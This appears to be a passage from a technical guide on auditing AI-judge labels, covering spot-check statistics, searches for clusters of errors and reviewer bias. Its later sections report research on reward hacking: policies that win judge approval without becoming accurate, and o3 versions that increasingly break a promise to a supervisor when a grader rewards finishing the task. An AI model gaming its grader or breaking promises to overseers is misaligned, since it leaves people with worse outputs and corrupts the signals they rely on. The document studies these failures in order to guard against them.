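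A single correlation over all the items cannot replace these counts. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels in one dataset so that judges with a strong position bias failed together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent even though their majority verdicts had become less reliable.

Confident errors are rare, so the test needs a fairly large sample. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 human labels to choose a voting rule. At the running example's 5% error rate, 100 kept labels would contain only about five confident errors, and 400 would contain about 20. If a candidate repeated 10 of those 20, its true repeat rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. That range is too wide to rank similar candidates, but 20 errors are enough to reject a judge that repeats nearly all of them.

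## Checking a sample of confident labels by hand

AI judges share many of their confident errors, so the surest way to learn how many kept labels are wrong is to have people review some of those labels. A spot check, which reviews a random sample, gives a usable estimate of the overall error rate with little work. It is much worse at finding small slices of the data where errors are concentrated, which requires a deliberate search. That search needs a separate sample because it focuses on places where errors are common, and including its results would make the overall error rate look too high.

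### Estimating the error rate

In the running example, 400 of the 8,000 kept labels are wrong. If people check 200 kept labels at random, they will find about 10 errors. For 10 errors in 200 labels, the exact 95% interval is 2.4% to 9.0%, or about 190 to 720 wrong labels among the 8,000. A sample of this size would contain 10 or more errors if the true rate were 2.4%, or 10 or fewer if it were 9.0%, only 2.5% of the time in each case.

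Four times as many checks would roughly halve the interval, to 3.6–6.7% if people found 40 errors in 800. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 200 checks would give about the same precision for 8 million kept labels. If people find no errors in 300 checks, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, as in the earlier table of slice guarantees.

All of this depends on choosing the labels at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what an audit establishes without that assumption. In the example, 10 labels are wrong, 190 are right, and the other 7,800 could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 97.6%. A developer who checks the first 200 labels in the file, or 200 that look suspicious, has strictly established little more than this range.

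### How many labels to check at each confidence level

A developer can also divide the kept labels into confidence bands and sample at random within each band, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If band j holds a share πⱼ of the kept labels, and eⱼ is the error rate people find there, then

estimated error rate = Σ πⱼ eⱼ

Checking a sample by hand works even if the judge's confidence is badly miscalibrated. The confidence only sorts labels into bands, and the human checks measure the error rate in each band. If 20% of the labels at 0.99 confidence are wrong, reviewers will find that about 20% of the labels they check in that band are wrong.

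The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one sample to the next, is approximately

Σ πⱼ² × (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) × eⱼ(1 − eⱼ) / nⱼ

Here people check nⱼ of the Nⱼ labels in band j, and eⱼ is the band's true error rate. Because πⱼ is squared, a large band with few checks adds a lot of uncertainty. The table splits the running example into three invented bands and compares three ways of dividing 200 checks among them.

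| Confidence | Kept labels | Error rate | Equal checks | In proportion to size | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 6,000 | 3.5% | 67 | 150 | 131 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 1,500 | 8% | 67 | 38 | 48 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 500 | 14% | 66 | 12 | 21 |
| Typical error of the estimate | | | 1.80 points | 1.51 points | 1.47 points |

Neyman allocation minimises the variance by making nⱼ proportional to πⱼ√(eⱼ(1 − eⱼ)). It requires the error rates that the audit is meant to estimate, so Choi and colleagues approximate it in two stages. People first check about ten labels in each band, and the developer uses the results to divide up the remaining checks. A band with no errors in its first ten would otherwise get no more checks, so the method adds half an error to each band's count.

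The weights matter whenever the number of checks in each band isn't proportional to the band's size. If people check the same number of labels in each of the three bands, they might find 2, 5 and 9 errors. The unweighted error rate would be 16 in 200, or 8%, but the weighted estimate would be 4.5%, much closer to the true 5%.

Choi and colleagues compared ways of dividing human checks among confidence bands, using GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They knew every right answer, so they could simulate 5,000 audits and compare each estimate with the model's true accuracy of 80.5%. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each band got the same number of checks and 2.46 when checks were proportional to band size. Neyman allocation with the true error rates would have given 2.41.

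Most of that improvement comes from avoiding a bad allocation. By the usual formula, 200 checks drawn at random without bands would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. In the running example, a plain random sample has a typical error of 1.52 points, almost the same as proportional bands. A developer who doesn't want to keep track of bands loses little precision by drawing one random sample.

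### Using a second judge to save human labels

Another way to stretch a small human budget is to have a second judge review all the kept labels, then correct its count for its own mistakes. Let f be the share of kept labels it disputes, r the share of wrong labels it disputes, and a the share of right ones. The error rate e then follows from

f = re + a(1 − e), so e = (f − a) / (r − a)

The second judge from the previous section that repeats half of the first judge's errors disputes 200 of the 400 wrong labels and 200 of the 7,600 right ones. So f is 0.05, r is 0.5 and a is 0.026, and the formula gives the true error rate of 5%.

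People still have to label examples to measure r and a. Choi and colleagues compare the number of labels this takes with the number that direct checking needs for the same precision. The ratio of direct labels to calibration labels is

e(1 − e)(r − a)² / [e√(r(1 − r)) + (1 − e)√(a(1 − a))]²

A ratio above 1 means the second judge saves human work. In the example it is 0.34, so the developer would need about three times as many human labels as with direct checking. The formula also favors the second judge because it assumes unlimited free verdicts and a ready supply of labels already known to be wrong. But at a 5% error rate, people must check about 20 labels to find each wrong one.

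When eight models judged each other's MMLU-Pro answers, only 6 of the 56 pairings had a ratio above 1. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate without telling right answers from wrong ones. The best ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. There, the second judge saved money once a human label cost more than about $0.09. In the least favourable of the six pairings, it saved money only if a human label cost more than $21.55.

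A second judge is more useful when the developer combines its verdicts with the errors that people find directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates e, r and a together from a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels. It restricts r and a to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. A version that let r and a differ between confidence bands lowered it by up to about 30% when human labels were scarce, which corresponds to a typical error about 16% smaller.

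Their analysis also shows that when errors are rare, the estimate is most sensitive to misjudging a, the share of right labels that the second judge disputes. At a 5% error rate, misjudging a by one point shifts the estimate 19 times as much as misjudging r by one point.

### Why random checks miss small slices

A random sample will usually reveal a large problem, such as the 500-comparison slice from the section on guarantees. Of 200 checks, about a dozen would fall in that slice, and most of those labels would be wrong. The sample is much more likely to miss a smaller slice.

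Suppose that 40 of the 8,000 kept labels form a slice in which every label is wrong, for instance questions about one drug. They make up 0.5% of the total, so the chance that 200 random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

One hit would not reveal the pattern, because it would be mixed in with about nine unrelated errors. The chance of two or more hits is 26%, and of three or more, 8%. People would have to check about 1,000 labels to have a 90% chance of at least three hits, and someone would still need to notice what those hits had in common.

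### Searching where errors gather

Researchers studied this problem in ordinary classifiers before AI judges were common. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) describe an image classifier trained only on images of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It learned to rely on colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Reviewing only low-confidence labels would miss this error, but a person who found one such dog would know to check other white dogs.

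Their method has two steps. It first divides the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. It then picks a group, asks a person to check one random item from it, and uses the answer to decide where to look next. For every group it computes a score:

score = error rate found so far + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of checks, and n is the number in that group. The second term is a bonus for groups that people have barely checked, so a few lucky correct labels don't rule a group out. The table shows how this might work for a judge after 40 checks.

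| Kept labels | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner is over 200 words longer | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.34 |
| Other prompts that state an opinion | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| All the rest | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The next item to check comes from the group with longer winners. The full method also subtracts the cost of each check and gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of unchecked items.

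Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, product reviews and pictures of cats and dogs, mostly after removing some kinds of examples from the training data. Errors clustered more in their groups than in random groups of the same sizes, and on the pictures the whole method beat random checking. The search soon concentrated on white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and largely ignored the white cats, which were included in it.

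The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If a judge favours an angry tone and no feature records tone, the search will do no better than random checks. The tests also let people check 20% of the confident predictions, which would be 1,600 labels in the running example.

### Errors that the confidence already predicts

The study counted any mistake above a confidence of 0.65 as a discovery. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that a well-calibrated classifier should be wrong on 35% of its predictions at that level. A search that finds errors at the expected rate hasn't uncovered a weakness. They propose dividing the number of errors by the number that the confidence predicts:

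discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

If people check 50 labels at a confidence of 0.95, the confidence predicts 2.5 errors. Finding 10 gives a ratio of 4.

Their own search rewards each error by ln(1 / (1 − confidence)), so the reward is 4.6 for an error at 0.99 confidence and 2.3 for one at 0.9. It also favours discoveries spread across the data. On the cat and dog pictures, its median discovery ratio was 1.6 times that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' search. On two sets of film text, where most of the overconfidence was at confidence levels just above 0.65, the searches performed about equally well.

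*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) found that the 2016 method had a ratio of about 1 on two of three image sets, no better than random checks. On the third set, the method found errors at nearly twice the expected rate, but so did random checks, because that classifier was overconfident in general. Each search could check only 50 of 2,000 pictures, a much smaller share than in the 2016 tests, so the method may have had little chance to learn where the errors were.

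Their alternative looks for unusually fragile predictions. It measures how much a picture must change before the classifier labels it differently, compares this with the amount for other predictions at the same confidence, and sends the most fragile ones to a person. On the cat and dog pictures, the first 20 checks found errors at about four times the expected rate. By 50 checks the ratio was lower but still above 2.

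The objection matters most to a developer who wants to understand the judge. Someone who only wants cleaner labels benefits from correcting any error, whether or not the judge's confidence score predicted it.

### Rules and tests that change one feature

Some errors are easier to catch with a short piece of code. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes rules, each at most 60 lines of code, for systems that analyse video, driving data and heart signals. One rule flags a car that disappears from a video for a moment and then returns, since real cars don't do that. The researchers checked 50 flagged cases per rule, and the model was wrong in 88–100% of them. Some of the errors had higher confidence than 94% of the model's detections.

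Those percentages don't measure what share of all errors the rules caught. Rules for judges will probably also be less precise, because a preference between two answers rarely violates anything as firm as the laws of motion. But some would be easy to write. A developer could flag kept labels where the winning code fails its tests, or where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Tests that change one feature apply more widely. The developer can delete an opinion from the prompt, as described earlier, or shorten the winning answer without removing content, and have a person review the comparison if the verdict changes. Like the search for fragile predictions, these tests need no human labels until a verdict changes, but they only test for biases the developer has thought of.

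*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that nobody has listed. A large language model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add a known bias. The judge then chooses an answer and explains its choice. If it chooses the wrong one, it must explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth. The large model reads these explanations and proposes new biases, such as a preference for novel information. It then adds each proposed bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench. If the judge makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list of known biases.

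The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, and the rewritten answers raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Some of the listed biases are probably noise, because the method counts any increase in the error rate, and rewriting that had no real effect would still produce an increase about half the time. A developer should treat the list as ideas to test on fresh comparisons.

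### When the reviewers are wrong

A spot check measures how often reviewers disagree with the judge, so their own mistakes enter the estimate. Suppose that reviewers overturn 80% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones. With a true error rate of 5%, they will overturn

0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%

of the labels they check, nearly twice the true rate. Right labels are so much more common that even a small chance of overturning them matters more than missing a fifth of the errors. Choi and colleagues give a correction of the same form as the one for a second judge:

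e = (share overturned − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05)

This recovers the 5% if the reviewers' own error rates are known. Measuring those rates requires some labels that experts have settled, and the correction assumes the rates are the same for every kind of comparison. That assumption fails if the reviewers share a bias with the AI judge. If they also favor polished formatting, they will miss most of the errors it causes, and the corrected estimate will still be too low.

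Reviewers may also defer to the judge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers, who tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as distrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Without seeing any suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags, the figure rose to 81–87%. GPT-4's measured performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags were the same.

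The task was subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so experts judging clear errors may defer less. But even a moderate effect would distort a spot check. If seeing the verdict leads reviewers to approve half the errors they would otherwise catch, they will find only 5 of the 10 errors in 200 labels, and the estimated error rate will fall from 5% to 2.5%.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers the judge's label but makes them select their own instead of clicking "approve". That may not be enough, since most of Schroeder and colleagues' workers also had to select the tags themselves. Blind review is safer. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), a study of how language models continue conversations, reviewers saw neither the judge's label nor its reasons. On a hard set of examples, they agreed with GPT-5.4 mini's labels 87% of the time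 but with the full GPT-5.4's only 77% of the time. Showing them the labels might have hidden this difference. When reviewers check kept labels, the developer should mix in some routed comparisons so that they can't guess that the judge was confident.

The evidence is mixed on whether blind review takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling emotions in text took about 50% longer when they couldn't see the model's labels. In a much larger experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found that visible suggestions saved no time. Even if blind review does take 50% longer, 200 blind checks would take about as long as 300 checks with the judge's verdict visible, which is reasonable for an estimate that the judge hasn't influenced.

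Blind reviewers still make slips, but repeated review reduces them. In the study mentioned earlier, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. The simplest explanation is that each choice had a 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference. The table shows how many right labels reviewers would wrongly overturn, on average, in a spot check of 200 labels where 190 are right, if slips are independent and the majority decides.

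| Chance of a slip | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 38 | 20 | 11 |

Three reviewers are enough for clear comparisons, but on matters of taste even five would overturn about as many correct labels as there are wrong ones to find. Sending only overturned labels for further review takes less work, but it misses the errors that the first reviewer approved. A developer who does this should also repeat the review on a random sample of the approved labels.

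Repeated review can't settle legitimate disagreement. If five careful reviewers split 3–2, the developer should record the split instead of counting the label as right or wrong. A high share of split decisions suggests the judge is too confident about matters of taste, which is a different problem from preferring padded answers.

### What to do with a finding

Correcting the wrong labels found in a spot check barely improves the data. In the running example, it reduces errors from 400 to 390. The benefit is much larger if one of the errors leads the developer to a slice with many errors. Reviewing all 40 labels about the drug would remove 40 errors, whereas finding that many at random would take about 800 reviews.

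Before doing that, the developer should confirm the pattern with about ten more checks in the suspected slice. Automatically reversing every label there works only if nearly all of them are wrong. In a slice where 60% of the labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 40% wrong.

Relabelling repairs the existing data, but the judge will make the same mistake on the next batch. If an unwritten convention caused the errors, adding it to the rubric may be enough. For a reward model, *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes retraining on human-labelled pairs. It rewrites the worse answer to include the feature that misleads the model, then trains the model to still prefer the better one. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids retraining by editing the part of the model that converts its internal representation into a score. On a new dataset, it chooses which features to correct using only the answers and scores,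 without human labels.

Such corrections can go too far, as with the newer reward models that came to penalise length. After each correction, the developer needs to reset the routing threshold and spot-check a new set of labels, because a fix will usually look good on the examples that prompted it.

The most cautious response is to send the whole slice to people, whatever the judge's confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest a similar approach: preventing a model from making predictions on inputs from a group where it has made confident errors. This works even if nobody understands the cause, as long as software can recognise the slice, but it permanently increases human work. For a slice that makes up 500 of the 8,000 kept labels, people would have to judge 2,500 comparisons per batch instead of 2,000. The next section covers how such checks change what a policy can gain by exploiting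 the judge.

### What the checks cost

The cost comparison in the first section put human judgments at about $4.20 each. The table applies that price to the 8,000 kept labels. For the test that changes one feature, the table assumes that 5% of verdicts change.

| Method | Human reviews | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot check | 200 | $840 | A rough overall error rate |
| Spot check with three reviewers per label | 600 | $2,520 | The same, with fewer slips |
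| Changing one feature in every comparison | 400 | $1,680 | Verdicts that depend on that feature |
| Guided search with a 20% budget | 1,600 | $6,720 | Slices with many errors, if the features can describe them |
| Reviewing every kept label | 8,000 | $33,600 | Most of the errors |

The one-feature test also needs 8,000 extra verdicts from the judge, but a cheap judge can supply those for a few dollars at most.

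Checking labels by hand is expensive when it requires experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. At that rate, 200 comparisons taking six minutes each would cost $10,000. The paper's method reduces the number of labels needed to measure how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. It draws 20 random samples and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole dataset. Experts then label only that sample. Across 15 datasets, this needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. However, the method measures correlation, not an error rate, and if the other models make the same errors as the judge, the chosen sample can contain too few of those errors.

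For ordinary comparisons, a developer who has capacity for 600 reviews could use 200 for a blind random spot check and 100 for second and third opinions on its results. The other 300 could go to comparisons that a rule or a one-feature test flagged, where each review is more likely to find an error and show what caused it.

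## What happens when a model is trained on routed labels

Confident errors can do more damage in training than their share of the labels suggests. Training makes a policy produce more of the kinds of answers that win comparisons, so if the judge confidently prefers a bad kind of answer, that kind can go from rare to common. In several 2026 experiments, policies won more approval from an AI judge without becoming more accurate. None of the studies reviewed here had people label the uncertain comparisons, so the risk to a routed pipeline is an inference.

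### How a rare error becomes common

In a common training method, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) points out that the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose seven answers score 0.5 and one scores 1. The average is about 0.56, so the answer that scored 1 has an advantage of about +0.44 and the others have about −0.06. Training makes the top-scoring answer more likely, even if people would have ranked it last.

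The effect compounds with each round of training. If heavily padded answers start at 1% of what the policy writes and each round doubles their odds, their share is about 7% after three rounds, 24% after five and 56% after seven. The policy only has to write such an answer occasionally for this to happen. It doesn't need to intend the result or know anything about the judge, the threshold or the reviewers.

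The judge stays the same throughout, but it receives more of the answers it gets wrong. Suppose people would reverse 70% of the kept labels that favour heavy padding and 2% of the others.

| Share of kept labels that favour heavy padding | Error rate among all kept labels |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 36% |

A guarantee that the error rate will stay below 5% assumes that the mix of comparisons stays the same. If a developer made that guarantee when the share was 1%, the error rate would exceed 5% before the share reached 5%.

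### Three styles of answer

Suppose a policy can write plain, mildly padded or heavily padded answers, and the pipeline compares each one with a plain answer to the same prompt. People choose the mildly padded answer 40% of the time and the heavily padded one 30%. The judge has a length bias b of 1.5 for mild padding and 4 for heavy padding. With the formula d = q + b, its confidence in the padded answer is 0.75 for mild padding and 0.96 for heavy padding. The threshold is 0.9.

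| Style | Judge's confidence | Who decides | Win rate in training | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | People | 50% | 50% |
| Mildly padded | 0.75 | People | 40% | 40% |
| Heavily padded | 0.96 | The judge | 100% | 30% |

If the judge labelled everything, both padded styles would always win. Routing corrects for mild padding but leaves heavy padding with the highest reward. If a policy moved entirely to heavy padding, its win rate in training would rise from 50% to 100%, while its win rate with people would fall to 30%.

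The dip at mild padding offers some protection. A policy that lengthened its answers a sentence at a time would start losing before it reached the heavy style, and training would push it back. But a policy's answers to one prompt can vary a lot. If 1% are heavily padded, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain at least one, and training can reinforce that style without the policy ever passing through mild padding. The dip also depends on the threshold. If the developer lowered it to 0.7 to save human work, the judge would decide the mild comparisons too, and the dip would disappear.

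The example treats the win rate as the reward. A real reward model might learn one overall effect of length from both kinds of label, which could remove either the dip or the heavy style's advantage, depending on how many labels each style has.

Some pipelines compare two of the policy's own answers instead of using a fixed reference. Once nearly every answer is heavily padded, the judge's bias toward padding favors neither answer and its confidence drops, so more comparisons go to people, who can then only choose the better of two padded answers.

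### What spot checks do to the incentive

Suppose people check a share a of the kept labels and replace only the labels they check. The heavy style then wins

(1 − a) × 1 + a × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7a

of its comparisons. Checking 200 of 8,000 labels (a = 0.025) lowers its win rate from 100% to about 98%. The rate falls below the plain style's 50% only when a exceeds 71%. Even if people never chose a heavily padded answer, they would have to check more than half of the kept labels to remove its advantage.

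A small check can still remove heavy padding's advantage if it leads the developer to send people every comparison that includes a heavily padded answer. Heavy padding then wins 30% of the time and becomes the least rewarded of the three styles, although the policy may later find another style that the judge overrates.

### Experiments where approval rose and accuracy didn't

Mathematics problems are useful for studying this because an answer key shows whether training makes the model more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without the key. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%.

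As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead. The gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The judge's reward, rather than the training method, therefore likely caused the inflation.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a short format that discouraged reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. That limit was 79 points here, and the gap reached 74. When the policy could reason first and was right 84% of the time, the limit was 16 points and the gap was about 9. Exploitation of this kind should therefore be worst on tasks that the policy mostly fails.

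In three of five runs with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. Acceptance did not rise in the other two.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with separate judges that stayed fixed throughout, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with five of the judges, on 200 test problems before training and after 150 steps.

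| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, while average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points at any stage. In the control, which rewarded correct answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points could be chance. The judge may therefore not be why the smaller policy failed to improve, though that wouldn't explain the fall from 33% to 9%.

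Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern at Google DeepMind with much stronger models and harder problems. They trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training. The judge assessed one solution at a time. When it compared two solutions instead, as in the pipeline described here, the policy exploited it faster.

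Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained policies against those judges. When the judges gave a score immediately, the policies' reward eventually rose while their scores from the reference model fell.

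Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from the reference model. But Liu and colleagues examined the answers and found that the reference model was overrating them too. One of these policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A developer who monitored training with another AI judge could have mistaken these results for success.

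On a fixed test set, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference only slightly more than those that didn't, but the two groups had very different effects when used in training. A judge's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

### Training against several judges

Requiring several judges to agree doesn't necessarily prevent this. Zhou trained a policy on a reward that required approval from three judges from different model families. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which wasn't used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

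Before training, a second judge might catch a fair share of the first one's confident errors. But training on the labels they agree on favours answers that both judges overrate, so the second judge could catch fewer of them over time. This weakens the case for sending only the judges' disagreements to people.

### Judge strength or the gap between policy and judge

Researchers disagree about what makes exploitation faster. Kenton and colleagues argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In one test, they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. But this both weakened the judge and widened the gap between judge and policy, so the test can't show which mattered.

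Wang paired different policies with different judges to test whether a policy takes longer to exploit a judge that has a larger lead over it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was about six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger one. The first pair also had the larger gap in measured skill, but its policy reached Wang's main exploitation threshold in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second pair.

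Wang also measured the depth of exploitation. If a judge first accepts 16% of wrong answers and later accepts 47%, the depth is

(0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.37

Depth was lower for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations. Within each model family, depth was lower for the larger judge. Across families, size alone predicted depth poorly, since depth was 0.37 for Qwen 7B, 0.67 for Llama 8B and 0.85 for OLMo 7B.

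These results favour judge strength, but as Wang acknowledges, 12 combinations are too few to rule out the gap as an explanation. All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as their policies, and the exception solved about as many problems as its policy did. Kenton and colleagues' policy, in contrast, soon overtook its judge. Each explanation could therefore hold in the range its study covered. Either way, a judge that is stronger than the policy can still fail, as two much stronger judges did with Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy.

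### Models that come to favour what the grader wants

The selection described so far only repeats behavior that has been rewarded before. A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

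A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's wishes behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. If a version gives more weight to what the grader rewards, its two copies should behave differently.

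In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or the company's leadership during training. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others, and the study covers a single training run of an older model.

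*Physics of RL*, a mathematical analysis of a simplified training process, suggests one reason this might happen. It finds that more varied training favours reasoning about reward over separate habits that each score well on one kind of task.

A reward-seeking policy trained on routed labels could apply what it has learned about the judge to new kinds of prompts, without first discovering by chance which style scores well on each. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, and the three-style example doesn't depend on it.

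### Penalties on uncertain rewards

Some methods reduce a reward when the system is unsure of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards when value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. This reduced exploitation by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated control tasks. Singha assumes that the error in a reward is bounded by a quantity that grows with uncertainty. Confident errors violate this assumption because they are large even when uncertainty is low. In the three-style example, a penalty based on the judge's confidence would lower the heavy style's reward the least.

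Ono and colleagues tested a related method on language models. It asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before an answer's advantage switched sign. If a small change is enough, the answer gets less weight in training. In simplified form, the weight is

1 − ε × (distance from the group's average features) / |advantage|

where ε sets how cautious the method is. With ε = 0.05 and a distance of 1, an answer with an advantage of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with an advantage of 1 gets 0.95. An answer that the reward model overrates by a wide margin therefore keeps nearly all its influence.

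In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, the method did reduce exploitation and usually beat the alternatives, presumably because many of the errors were fragile. Averaging or comparing several reward models has the same blind spot. As Ono and colleagues recount, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that policies still exploit features that all the models wrongly reward.

### Limits on drift

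Another standard safeguard discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective:

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

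starting probability × e^(reward / τ)

Suppose a style starts in 1% of a model's answers and the rest are plain answers, which earn a reward of 0.5. The table compares the heavy style, which earns 1, with a better style, which people choose 60% of the time and which earns 0.6.

| Penalty strength τ | Final share of the heavy style | Final share of the better style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 1.2% |
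| 0.2 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 6.9% |

A strong penalty keeps heavy padding rare, but it also prevents nearly all real improvement. At every setting in the table, heavy padding gains at least as much as the better style, because the penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward, not on whether the reward is deserved. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that adding the penalty did not produce better policies in their experiments. By limiting drift, the penalty can still give a developer time to notice a problem.

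### Fresh checks and new thresholds

Human checks made before training can't reveal errors on answers the policy had not yet written. The developer therefore needs to repeat the blind spot check on kept labels for the current policy's answers. In the drift example, a developer who checks 200 kept labels would find on average 1.4 errors from heavy padding when heavily padded answers make up 1% of kept labels, 7 when they make up 5%, and 28 when they make up 20%. The problem gets easier to find as it spreads, but by then more bad labels will have affected the policy.

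The checks must be frequent enough to catch exploitation early. In 9 of Wang's 12 combinations, exploitation reached a depth of 0.3 within 25 training steps, so checking every 100 steps would have been too late. Larger policies or slower training may allow more time between checks.

Between checks, a developer can monitor coverage without collecting more human labels. In the three-style example, coverage rises as the policy moves from answers that people label to answers that the judge labels. An improving policy might also receive confident verdicts more often, so a jump in coverage is a reason to run a check early rather than proof of exploitation.

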